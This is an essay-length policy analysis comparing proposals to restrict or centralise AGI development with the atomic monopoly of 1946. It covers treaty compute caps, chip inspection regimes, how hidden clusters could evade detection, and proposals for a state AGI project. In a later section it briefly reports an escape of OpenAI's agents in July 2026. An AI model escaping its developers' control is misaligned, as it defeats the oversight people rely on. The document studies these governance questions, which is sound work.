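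The main test of the scientists' influence came after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Commission asked its advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which the advisers expected to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) met on October 29 and 30, and none endorsed a high-priority program.

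The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, so its advice did not depend on the bomb being impossible. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the bomb without conditions. They argued that it could become "a weapon of genocide", that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation. Fermi and Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. The same report called for more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use, so the committee was not against nuclear weapons in general.

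The commissioners disagreed about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), a memorandum to Truman, records that three of the five advised against developing it at that time. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and then build the bomb if the talks failed and the Defense Department agreed. All five accepted that the decision belonged to the president.

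By then Congress was pressing for the hydrogen bomb. Members of the Joint Committee had visited Berkeley and Los Alamos and, according to the commissioners, returned enthusiastic for an immediate program "at highest priority". The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, urged Truman to begin a crash program. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* says Truman complained that the military establishment was "blitzing" him into it, but that he seems to have had little real doubt about what he would decide.

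On January 31, 1950, Truman announced he had directed the Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950, Truman Library), he presented this as part of his duty as commander in chief. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, he told the Commission to decide the scale and pace of the program jointly with the Defense Department. William Foster recalled this instruction in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, written when he was acting secretary of defense. The Commission thus lost the argument over whether to build the bomb and also some of its control over how fast to build it.

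The advisers and most of the commissioners had agreed, but this did not change the outcome. The scientists had a legal right to give advice, and they had used it. Congressional oversight did not restrain the program either, because the overseers with full access to the secrets wanted a larger one. Secrecy also made it hard for opponents to appeal to the public. The General Advisory Committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy, but most of the argument took place in private. A state AGI laboratory with classified results could easily end up in the same position, overseen by a few well-informed legislators who mostly want it to go faster.

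Whether the committee's advice was good is still arguable. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, concluded a quarter of a century later in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. The dates give his view some support, because the United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union tested a bomb of comparable design, and so had some time to spare. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness and would have gone ahead. If Sakharov was right, renouncing the bomb would have given up the American lead without preventing a Soviet bomb.

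The advice later hurt Oppenheimer. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned him about what he had signed in 1949. According to the transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the majority had opposed the hydrogen bomb program itself, not just a crash program. The Commission withdrew his clearance by four votes to one. Its majority cited his character and associations, not his advice on the bomb. Even so, other scientists could see that their confidential advice might come up in a hearing of their own. The Commission controlled its advisers' access to secret information, without which they were of little use.

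### Private reactors under license

While the government expanded weapons production, companies became interested in using reactors to generate electricity. During 1950 several offered to finance, design, build and run reactors that would make both power and plutonium. They could not own such reactors because the 1946 Act allowed only the Commission to own plants that produced fissionable material. A nuclear power station of any size was such a plant, since a uranium reactor turns some of its fuel into plutonium as it runs.

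By 1954 Congress had several reasons to change the law. Britain was building a nuclear power station, and in June the Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid, so the monopoly seemed likely to leave the United States behind in civilian nuclear power. President Dwight Eisenhower had told the United Nations in December 1953 that he wanted to spread peaceful uses of atomic energy. Republicans controlled Congress, and many of them disliked public ownership of the electricity industry.

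On August 30, 1954, the U.S. Congress (1954) replaced the 1946 Act with one that let private companies own reactors under license but kept weapons a state monopoly. The new law set rules for construction permits and for the terms and revocation of licenses, and it provided for hearings and court review. Companies could also patent inventions for civilian use. The government still owned the nuclear fuel and leased it to them until Congress allowed private ownership of fuel in 1964.

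Legal permission did not immediately produce a private industry. The Commission owned the reactor at the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, and a local utility operated it. Utilities also worried that a serious accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's total liability to $560 million per accident, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. After the monopoly ended, private companies came to own much of the industry, while the public bore most of the insured risk.

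### Promoting and regulating in one agency

The 1954 Act gave the Commission two jobs that often conflicted. It had to encourage a nuclear industry, which it did by paying for research and helping utilities build reactors. It also had to decide whether those reactors were safe enough to license. Refusing a license would delay the industry Congress had told it to create and cast doubt on designs its own laboratories had developed.

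The conflict became harder to ignore as utilities ordered dozens of large reactors in the 1960s. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission's rules for environmental review did not comply with the law. At long public hearings that began the next year, engineers from the Commission's own laboratories testified that they had doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. Critics concluded that the agency was too committed to nuclear power to judge it impartially.

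Congress divided the Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over research and weapons work. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The oil crisis contributed to the timing of the split, because President Richard Nixon wanted one agency to run all energy research.

The split did little for oversight of the weapons plants, since the new regulator had no authority over most of them. Hanford had released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s, and people living nearby learned how much only in 1986, when the Department of Energy published thousands of pages of old records. The government ran its plants in secret and set its own safety rules, without the license hearings and court challenges that private reactors faced. This suggests that separating an AI regulator from the developer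 is not enough if the regulator has no authority over the developer. Sanders and Casar's department would have no laboratory to promote, so it would avoid the conflict between promotion and regulation. A private-only ban that created a public developer would need a separate regulator with authority over that developer.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

Spies at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American bomb, but fissionable material was scarce, and the Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium before they could test a bomb of their own. A trained AI model is a file, and someone who stole a copy of its weights could run it on rented chips the same day. A state monopoly on AGI would therefore depend much more on keeping secrets than the atomic monopoly did.

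Chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, because they are physical and expensive and only a few companies can make the best ones. But they have many lawful uses, so a government could hardly claim ownership of all of them. As researchers find better methods, a given ability also takes less computing, so the regulator would have to keep lowering its threshold to catch it. Nuclear regulators could also tell most civilian fuel from bomb fuel by measuring its share of uranium-235, which is a few percent for most power reactors and generally about 90% for weapons. No similar measurement separates an AI model that writes business software from one that attacks computers, since the same model may do both.

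The government was practically the only large customer for fissionable material in 1946, so the ban put almost nobody out of business. A government that took over AGI development today would have to serve OpenAI's billion or so users, leave them to companies selling older models, or cut them off. Congress gave up the monopoly on reactors in 1954, before the country had any commercial nuclear power stations. With AI, an industry that already has customers would immediately start pressing the government to allow private development again.

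The other large difference is that atomic technology came from within the government. In 1946 Truman could order other parts of the government to hand over their plants, patents and contracts, whereas a government today would have to buy the AI companies, seize them with compensation or hire them. The expense would also be far larger. In January 1951, during the Korean War, Congress added $1.065 billion to the atomic budget, mainly for new plants. That is roughly $13 billion in today's prices, or about four months of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. Under the contractor system, a government could get around the staffing problem by taking ownership of the models and leaving the research teams with their present employers, but it would then depend on the same companies it had just forbidden to do this work for themselves.

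Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She points out that the comparison has spread well beyond analysts. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She objects partly because the two technologies cause harm differently. A nuclear weapon kills when a leader orders its use, whereas an AI company releases a model to the public and the harm comes later, when some users use it for hacking, biological weapons or market manipulation. She thinks the government needs time and space to deal with the real security risks of frontier AI, and that a race could leave it little of either.

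A defender of the analogy can accept these differences between the technologies and still argue that the 1946 Act is a useful model for institutions. The Act designated who would build the technology, closed the loophole for other agencies, kept skilled contractors at work and provided for compensation. An AI law would have to do the same. The point about public release could even support a monopoly. If the danger comes from millions of users, a state laboratory that never released its models would remove much of that danger, along with most of the benefits to those users.

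This reply works less well against another part of Gibbons's argument. She thinks the nuclear comparison is helpful in one respect, as a warning against giving single individuals enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies can decide to release models that might eventually harm millions. Moving AGI from a company to the state would take that decision from a chief executive, but the arrangements of 1946 would give it to the president. The Atomic Energy Commission had five members, expert advisers and oversight by a congressional committee, and Truman still made the hydrogen bomb decision himself.

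## Treaty proposals with one international laboratory or none

In June 1946, weeks before Congress gave the US government its atomic monopoly, the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb. The Soviet Union would not accept the terms, and the two countries built separate arsenals. Some AI proposals return to this idea and would take AGI development away from national governments as well as companies. One would give the work to a single international laboratory, while another would ban it until researchers know how to control the result.

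### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory, created by treaty, that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would stop everyone else from developing it, and the ban would cover national AGI projects as well as private ones.

Any training run of more than 10^24 operations would count as advanced work, and members would order cloud companies to block such runs on their territory. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs for business reasons. That may work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their hardware, but Google trains models in its own data centers and would have to enforce the limit on itself. In the longer term, members would also keep a directory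 of AI chips and refuse to export them to countries outside the treaty.

Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest a second, lower limit, above which national authorities would monitor and audit training runs. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a stricter rule for runs between the two limits. A company could train a model only after convincing a consortium-certified regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. The consortium would set the upper limit and lower it as researchers found ways to get more ability from less computation. It would therefore be both a developer and a rule-maker, like the Atomic Energy Commission, and would extend its own monopoly each time it lowered the limit. It would also maintain an emergency system for halting training runs and withdrawing models. Officials would rehearse using the system, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT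 offline for a few minutes.

The consortium would recruit leading researchers from around the world, taking into account their expertise, conflicts of interest, security and nationality. Its main attraction would be that the work was illegal everywhere else. Staff would have to accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, secrecy agreements backed by prison terms, and a ban on similar projects after they left. They would work in separate compartments, on computers cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a large organization can keep a secret. The project is a poor example because it hid its work from the public but not from the Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

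Security also conflicts with wide membership. Every country will want its own scientists inside the laboratory, and each new group adds a possible leak. Hausenloy and colleagues would let any state join the moratorium but restrict the most sensitive research to a smaller group. Most members would then have to trust a laboratory they could not fully inspect.

The research would begin with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Scientists would try to match its abilities with designs whose limits they could prove, and would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded. Otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that such designs work. They also warn that a method that gets GPT-4's abilities from a smaller model might make the largest models far more powerful. The laboratory would have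 to vet its findings before sharing them, even with member states.

Members would first receive scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Copying such results costs almost nothing, so every member could have them. If the laboratory later built safe general systems, members would share the profits "equitably". The proposal doesn't specify a formula, and one would be difficult to negotiate. Dividing the profits by population would favor India and China, while the United States could argue that it should receive the most because it had closed the most valuable companies.

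### Miotti's later proposals

Andrea Miotti, who helped to write both 2023 papers, runs ControlAI, the group that drafted Alex Sobel's bill in Britain. He developed the laboratory plan further in *A Narrow Path* (2024), written with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. *A Narrow Path* proposes that countries first adopt rules to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions, and only then develop powerful AI under human control. It keeps the laboratory, under the name Global Unit for AI Research and Development. A separate safety commission would make the rules and a tribunal would settle disputes, which reduces the conflict of interest in the original design.

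In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) proposes a treaty under which nobody may build superintelligence. Each country would prohibit it at home, and if an outsider tried to build it, the members would respond with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. He repeated the call for a prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in Time magazine in September 2026.

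His proposals included a prohibition from the start. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft he wrote with Wasil, proposed that states ban human-level AI and superintelligence, and left the international organization to later negotiations. The June 2026 essay does not reject the laboratory, and a ban on superintelligence would leave room for one that built weaker systems. But a government that adopted the essay's plan would agree to a universal ban without a public developer to take over the work.

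### A treaty under which nobody builds

The most detailed plan of this kind is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty that could stop development for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, much like the second part of the definition in S. 5493. Nobody can safely test for that, so the treaty limits the computation used in training. It presumes that any unauthorized training run over its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove what a model can do or what its developer intended.

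The treaty would ban anyone from training with more than 10^24 operations. It would require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and leave smaller ones unregulated. Further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect could use at most 10^23 operations. Governments could not recall these models, because many people have copies, but they could limit further improvements.

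These limits are very low. Astra's estimated training computation is about 940 times the upper limit, and S. 5493 would set its pause threshold at ten times that limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded the upper limit in 2025, at about 4 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will make future models trained at the limit more capable than today's.

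The treaty would also bring the world's AI chips under supervision. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the treaty's authorities. Owners would keep their chips, although some with small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. The threshold is 16 because, on optimistic assumptions, that many H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a hobbyist would not break the main limit by accident, and breaking it deliberately with so few chips would take a long time.

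Inspectors at the declared sites would use cameras and power readings and rerun declared jobs to check what the chips were doing. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so the limit would make large training runs impractical while letting a data center serve customers. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

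Limits on chips would not be enough, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods for general AI, training spread over many small sites, and faster AI chips. Member states could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials and other specific applications would remain legal, and such projects could get permission to exceed 10^24 operations.

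Scher and colleagues compare the research rules to the "restricted data" provisions of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which covered a physicist's private calculations. American courts have never settled whether such a rule violates the First Amendment. The best chance came in 1979, when the government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI methods would affect far more people than the restrictions on bomb physics did and would almost certainly raise the question again.

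An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy. A Coalition Technical Body below it would keep the register of chips, review training runs and decide which research to prohibit. Members could use sanctions and export controls against a violator and, if these failed, act directly to disrupt the violator's project.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once researchers have a record of several years of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Another possible condition is a globally monitored AI development project. An international laboratory might therefore follow the halt, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues would open one at the beginning.

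### Aguirre's plan for tools without AGI

Anthony Aguirre wants companies to stay in business but not develop AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one or two of these can be useful and manageable. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but narrow, and a driverless car is autonomous but can do only one job. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and thinks they could provide most of what people want from AI, including medical and scientific advances.

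To enforce the distinction, he would make developers of systems that combine all three properties strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, and give makers of more limited systems legal protection. The most capable systems would need strong guarantees of safety and control before anyone developed them. A hard cap would limit training to 10^27 operations and running a system to 10^20 operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. Chip makers would build some of the enforcement into the hardware.

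Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than the limit in the other two plans, and Astra falls just below it. For today's leading models, his proposal therefore depends more on liability and regulation than on the cap. Regulators would also have to look beyond training, because a company can turn a general chatbot into an autonomous agent without training a new model, by connecting it to software that lets it act and prompting it repeatedly. A tool that had passed inspection could become something close to AGI this way.

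### One training run under three regimes

The hypothetical company from earlier sections plans a run of 4 × 10^27 operations for autumn 2027. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, half a million H100s would finish it in about three months.

Under the MAGIC plan, the run is 4,000 times the limit, so the cloud company has to refuse it. The consortium could lawfully carry out the same run, but its scientists would first have to match GPT-4 with a design they could prove safe, then work upward. They might need many years to reach this size, if they reach it at all. The company's engineers could apply to join the consortium.

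Scher and colleagues' treaty makes the run illegal for the company, the Pentagon and any international body. The data center can still run existing models with inspectors on site, so the company can keep selling its current products to its customers. It can also train a new general model with up to 10^24 operations if it lets officials examine its code and data, uses only approved methods, and gets written permission from an American inspector and a Chinese one. Both inspectors must be on site, and either can refuse permission.

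Aguirre's cap would also stop the run, which is four times the limit. But the company could cut the run to just under 10^27 operations, about the size of Astra's. If the company expected the model to be highly autonomous, general and capable, it would have to show in advance that it could control the model, and it would be liable for any harm. A narrower or less autonomous model would face lighter rules. A private company would own the model in either case.

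### The state capacity that enforcement needs

A government would be very unlikely to miss a secret attempt at the company's training run. The run would take 8,000 years on 16 H100s, so finishing it in a practical time would require an enormous site. Data centers with 100,000 chips are visible from their size and power use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are less sure about data centers with 1,000 chips, and they expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

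The treaty's own limit of 10^24 operations is much harder to enforce. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s would reach it in about 12 days. A state that hid one such cluster could break the treaty many times a year, although it would need more than a century to match the company's planned run. The importance of these violations depends on how dangerous a model trained with 10^24 operations can become, which is why the treaty relies so heavily on its research ban.

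Governments would also have to track new chips from the factory onward. This is easier, because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Inspectors would mostly need to watch fewer than six firms, though China is developing its own supply chain.

The inspections would need a large technical staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear facilities, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Inspectors of AI facilities would have to read training code as well as count equipment. Chips that could securely report their own activity would reduce the work, but Scher and colleagues expect that developing them will take two to five years.

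To enforce the research ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to progress at the frontier. Many would lose their jobs under the treaty and might sell their skills for banned research, but they could also be hired as inspectors. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. A similar program for AI researchers would be expensive at their current salaries but cost far less than a frontier laboratory.

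The MAGIC plan needs nearly all of this and a laboratory as well. Miotti and Wasil describe it as a "CERN for AI". CERN spends around $2 billion a year, and Anthropic spent about five times that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A consortium with an effective monopoly could work more slowly and cheaply than Anthropic. But if its members suspected that someone was cheating, they would want it to stay ahead, and its budget would soon grow to nearly the size of an AI company's.

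### *The Closing Window*

A government that sees no reason to stop AI today might want to later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines how it could lose the ability to do so. Peter Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, starts from the difference between training a model and running it. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Governments can monitor training sites fairly easily, but the chips running a model could be almost anywhere.

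Deleting a dangerous model may not help, because developers make many copies during training and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that all of them are gone. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so such a model could fit on the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

Better methods would also make any limit on computation less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, developers could train a model as capable as Astra with fewer than 10^24 operations between about 20 months and six years from now. Barnett classes this progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a technique. He thinks governments could still reverse other obstacles, such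 as the political influence of AI companies.

The treaty allows people to keep running existing models because, in 2025, these did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is weaker now that AI systems do a substantial part of Anthropic's AI research with little supervision. If such systems can find better training methods, a ban that covers only human researchers would miss a growing share of the research, and inspectors would have to check what the permitted models were working on. Barnett acknowledges that such checks are much harder than looking for large training runs.

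Governments could end the chance for a treaty through their own actions. A state that expects a treaty may first stockpile chips, or put them in military data centers that it refuses to open to inspectors. Rivals would then have to consider that it might have a secret program, even if it didn't. A ban that covered only private developers and moved AGI work into classified laboratories would create the same problem and make a universal ban harder to agree on later.

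Barnett's recommendations are more modest than a halt. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. They would also begin exchanging information with China and require developers to report dangerous abilities. A weakness of the argument is that it gives no date. Barnett says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and concludes that governments should act early, but the same reasoning would have applied five years ago. The argument is a good reason to take precautions that impose little burden, but it is much less useful to a government deciding when to impose a halt.

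### Who would appoint and remove the people in charge

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to a ban because he thinks it would lead to a government monopoly. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he argued that an enforceable ban would require a "sanctioned venue and institution" for building superintelligence, and that a group of governments, which already have armies and police, would then control the most powerful technology ever made. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

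The objection is strong against MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues describe the laboratory's locks, cameras and staff contracts in some detail, but not who could appoint or dismiss its director. At CERN, a council of member states chooses the director-general, and this works partly because a particle collider wouldn't help anyone take over a country. A director with the world's only AGI might be able to resist dismissal. The host country could also seize the building, and Singapore would have trouble protecting it from a larger power.

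Scher and colleagues propose no laboratory, so Ball's objection applies to their proposal only if a laboratory is created after the halt. Their Executive Council would appoint a director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall that person early. But the council would act by consensus, so China or the United States could block the removal of a director-general it liked, even if the other country considered that person biased. If the two countries could not agree on a candidate, the post would stay empty.

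Requiring consensus would protect each power from the other, but it would also make the limits slow to change as research advances. In an emergency the director-general could lower the training threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. If a new method made models trained with 10^23 operations dangerous, a country benefiting from such models could withhold its approval and bring back the old limit.

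On authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues concede that tracking researchers and centralizing chips could help an abusive government. They reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people at a private company in control of superintelligence. This is a good argument for building nothing but a weaker one for MAGIC, because the consortium, like a national project, would also put a small group in charge of the technology.

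### Whether the great powers would join

Scher and colleagues admit that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. They estimate that if the United States paused, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. Their proposed treaty therefore offers members access to AI chips and denies it to everyone else.

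Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the same objection in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead, and say the others would need to enforce the ban strictly. They think the real uncertainty is whether leaders will come to believe in the danger. A leader who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would have no reason to want it first, but one who put the chance at 1% might take the risk to get ahead of a rival.

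American policy in 2026 was much closer to the second attitude, as Trump's speech to the UN in September made clear. Earlier that year, according to Miotti, the Trump administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. A government that keeps existing models from foreigners is unlikely to hand the next ones to an international laboratory. Other leaders at the meeting called for restraint. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

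The atomic negotiations of 1946 failed largely over who would give up an advantage first. The United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. An AI treaty would face a similar problem. Scher and colleagues say the United States would give up its lead under their plan, but American companies could keep running the best existing models while China could no longer train models to match them. Each government could reasonably argue that the terms favored the other. MAGIC offers both governments a share in future systems, which might make it easier for them to accept, provided they trusted each other enough to work in the same laboratory.

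Miotti argues that nuclear agreements also looked unlikely, and points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The comparison gives some hope for diplomacy, but Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They say one such failure with superintelligence could be fatal, so their treaty would have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which it is modeled.

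### Whether safety can be learned without building

Critics of a long halt argue that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to control them. Developers have often found unexpected abilities only after release. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what the model can do. The laboratory they propose would learn by building in small steps, but without a million users it would lack one of the main ways companies have found problems.

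Scher and colleagues agree that the hardest problems will probably appear only in very capable systems. They draw the opposite conclusion, because by then people may be unable to recover from a mistake. They also doubt that AI could quickly do the safety research. Early AGI systems might not be able to solve the problem, and researchers would have to trust the systems' work before the problem was solved.

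In the first years of a halt, researchers would have enough models to study. Astra and its competitors are far more capable than anything available when Scher and colleagues wrote, and nobody understands their inner workings well. The treaty's research rules would hinder safety work sooner than a shortage of models would. A technique that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too, and the treaty restricts methods that significantly increase general ability. Any new safety technique that needed more than 10^22 operations of training would first have to be added to the list of approved methods, and either the United States or China could block the addition.

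## A single US government project to build AGI

Even without a treaty, the US government could end private AGI work at home and take it over. In the simplest plan, Congress would ban companies from building AGI and create a federal agency to build it, which would hire the researchers who lost their jobs. The reasoning is that companies neglect safety because whoever reaches AGI first may win everything. A single agency with the best researchers and no domestic rival could spend longer on alignment.

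A single government project helps only if the government uses its monopoly to go slower. It has more money than any company and could go faster instead. American officials usually describe AI as a contest with China, and a contest between governments can end in sabotage or war. Officials also tend to know less about catastrophic AI risks than the leading companies do. Hiring the companies' researchers would bring that knowledge into the agency, but a program's experts may have little say over its purpose. In 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, although the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers had recommended against developing it.

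### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the Commission's recommendation

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a government AGI project would be under way in some form by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the researchers might not become government employees, and that the most likely arrangement was a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud companies, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

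Aschenbrenner's forecast is mainly about when officials would change their minds. He expected a consensus to form slowly as models improved, and then a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure, to make the matter urgent. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) had described a similar turning point, when researchers understand the remaining steps well enough for a crash program to save a lot of time. Governments may then suddenly lose interest in openness and international cooperation.

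In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and top priority for their supplies. It did not propose banning private work. Soon afterward, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) noted that the idea had had little influence on American policy, which still aimed at a general technological lead over China.

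Two years later Congress had not created the program. The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to use AI in science, borrowed the comparison with the Manhattan Project but did not take over any AGI developer. In June 2026 Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reported that Trump was exploring government stakes in AI companies so that the public could profit from them. Owning shares in competing companies would not merge them into one project. In October Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was still only demanding nationalization, arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

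Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed yet, because he gave the government until 2028. Some of the warnings he expected have come, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but the government has responded more weakly than he predicted. Events so far favor *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to his essay. The reply accepted as plausible that more spending would produce AGI and that AGI would be essential to military competition, but disputed that a government takeover would follow.

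### A private-only ban without a statute

The government might be able to stop private AGI work without outlawing it, by claiming most of the country's AI chips for its own project. Nobody else would then have enough for a frontier training run. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how the government could do this under the Defense Production Act, an emergency-powers law that lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities and make companies accept contracts for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, but that its feasibility is disputed, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

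The hypothetical company from earlier sections has rented half a million H100s for three months. Under such an order, its cloud provider would have to cancel the lease to serve the government project first. The company would have broken no law and would still own its models, but every other large American provider would have received the same order. It could look for chips abroad if the government allowed it to send its code there.

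This kind of ban wouldn't require a definition of AGI, so it avoids the main difficulty in drafting S. 5493. But it is less complete and less stable than a statute. Companies could keep looking for methods that need fewer chips, and private frontier work could resume as soon as the project released the hardware. The orders would affect ordinary customers too. If the government took all of OpenAI's computing power, ChatGPT would close. If it took only the half used for research, OpenAI could move some of the remaining chips from serving customers to training, and inspectors would have to watch for that.

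### How large a training run the government could buy

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated the largest training run that a national project could complete by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool private computing resources and spend about the same share of gross domestic product (GDP) as it had on its biggest past projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, and that share would be about $122 billion today. NASA's share peaked at 0.8% during the Apollo program, or about $244 billion today.

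One version of the calculation uses the Apollo figure for three years. Berg and Ho assume that 80% of the money goes to hardware and that chips do 30% more calculation per dollar each year, so the project ends up with as much computing power as about $780 billion would buy at first-year prices. An H100 performs about 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar of its price, which gives a total of 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second. Berg and Ho multiply this by the 8.64 million seconds in a 100-day run, by 0.4 because chips in a large run reach only about 40% of their theoretical speed, and by two because using less precise numbers doubles the speed. The result is about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

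A second calculation, based on trends in Nvidia's sales, puts the project's computing power at the equivalent of 27 million H100s and its training run at about 3 × 10^29 operations. Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10^29 operations falls between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, 210 times the estimate for Astra, and 50 times the hypothetical company's planned run.

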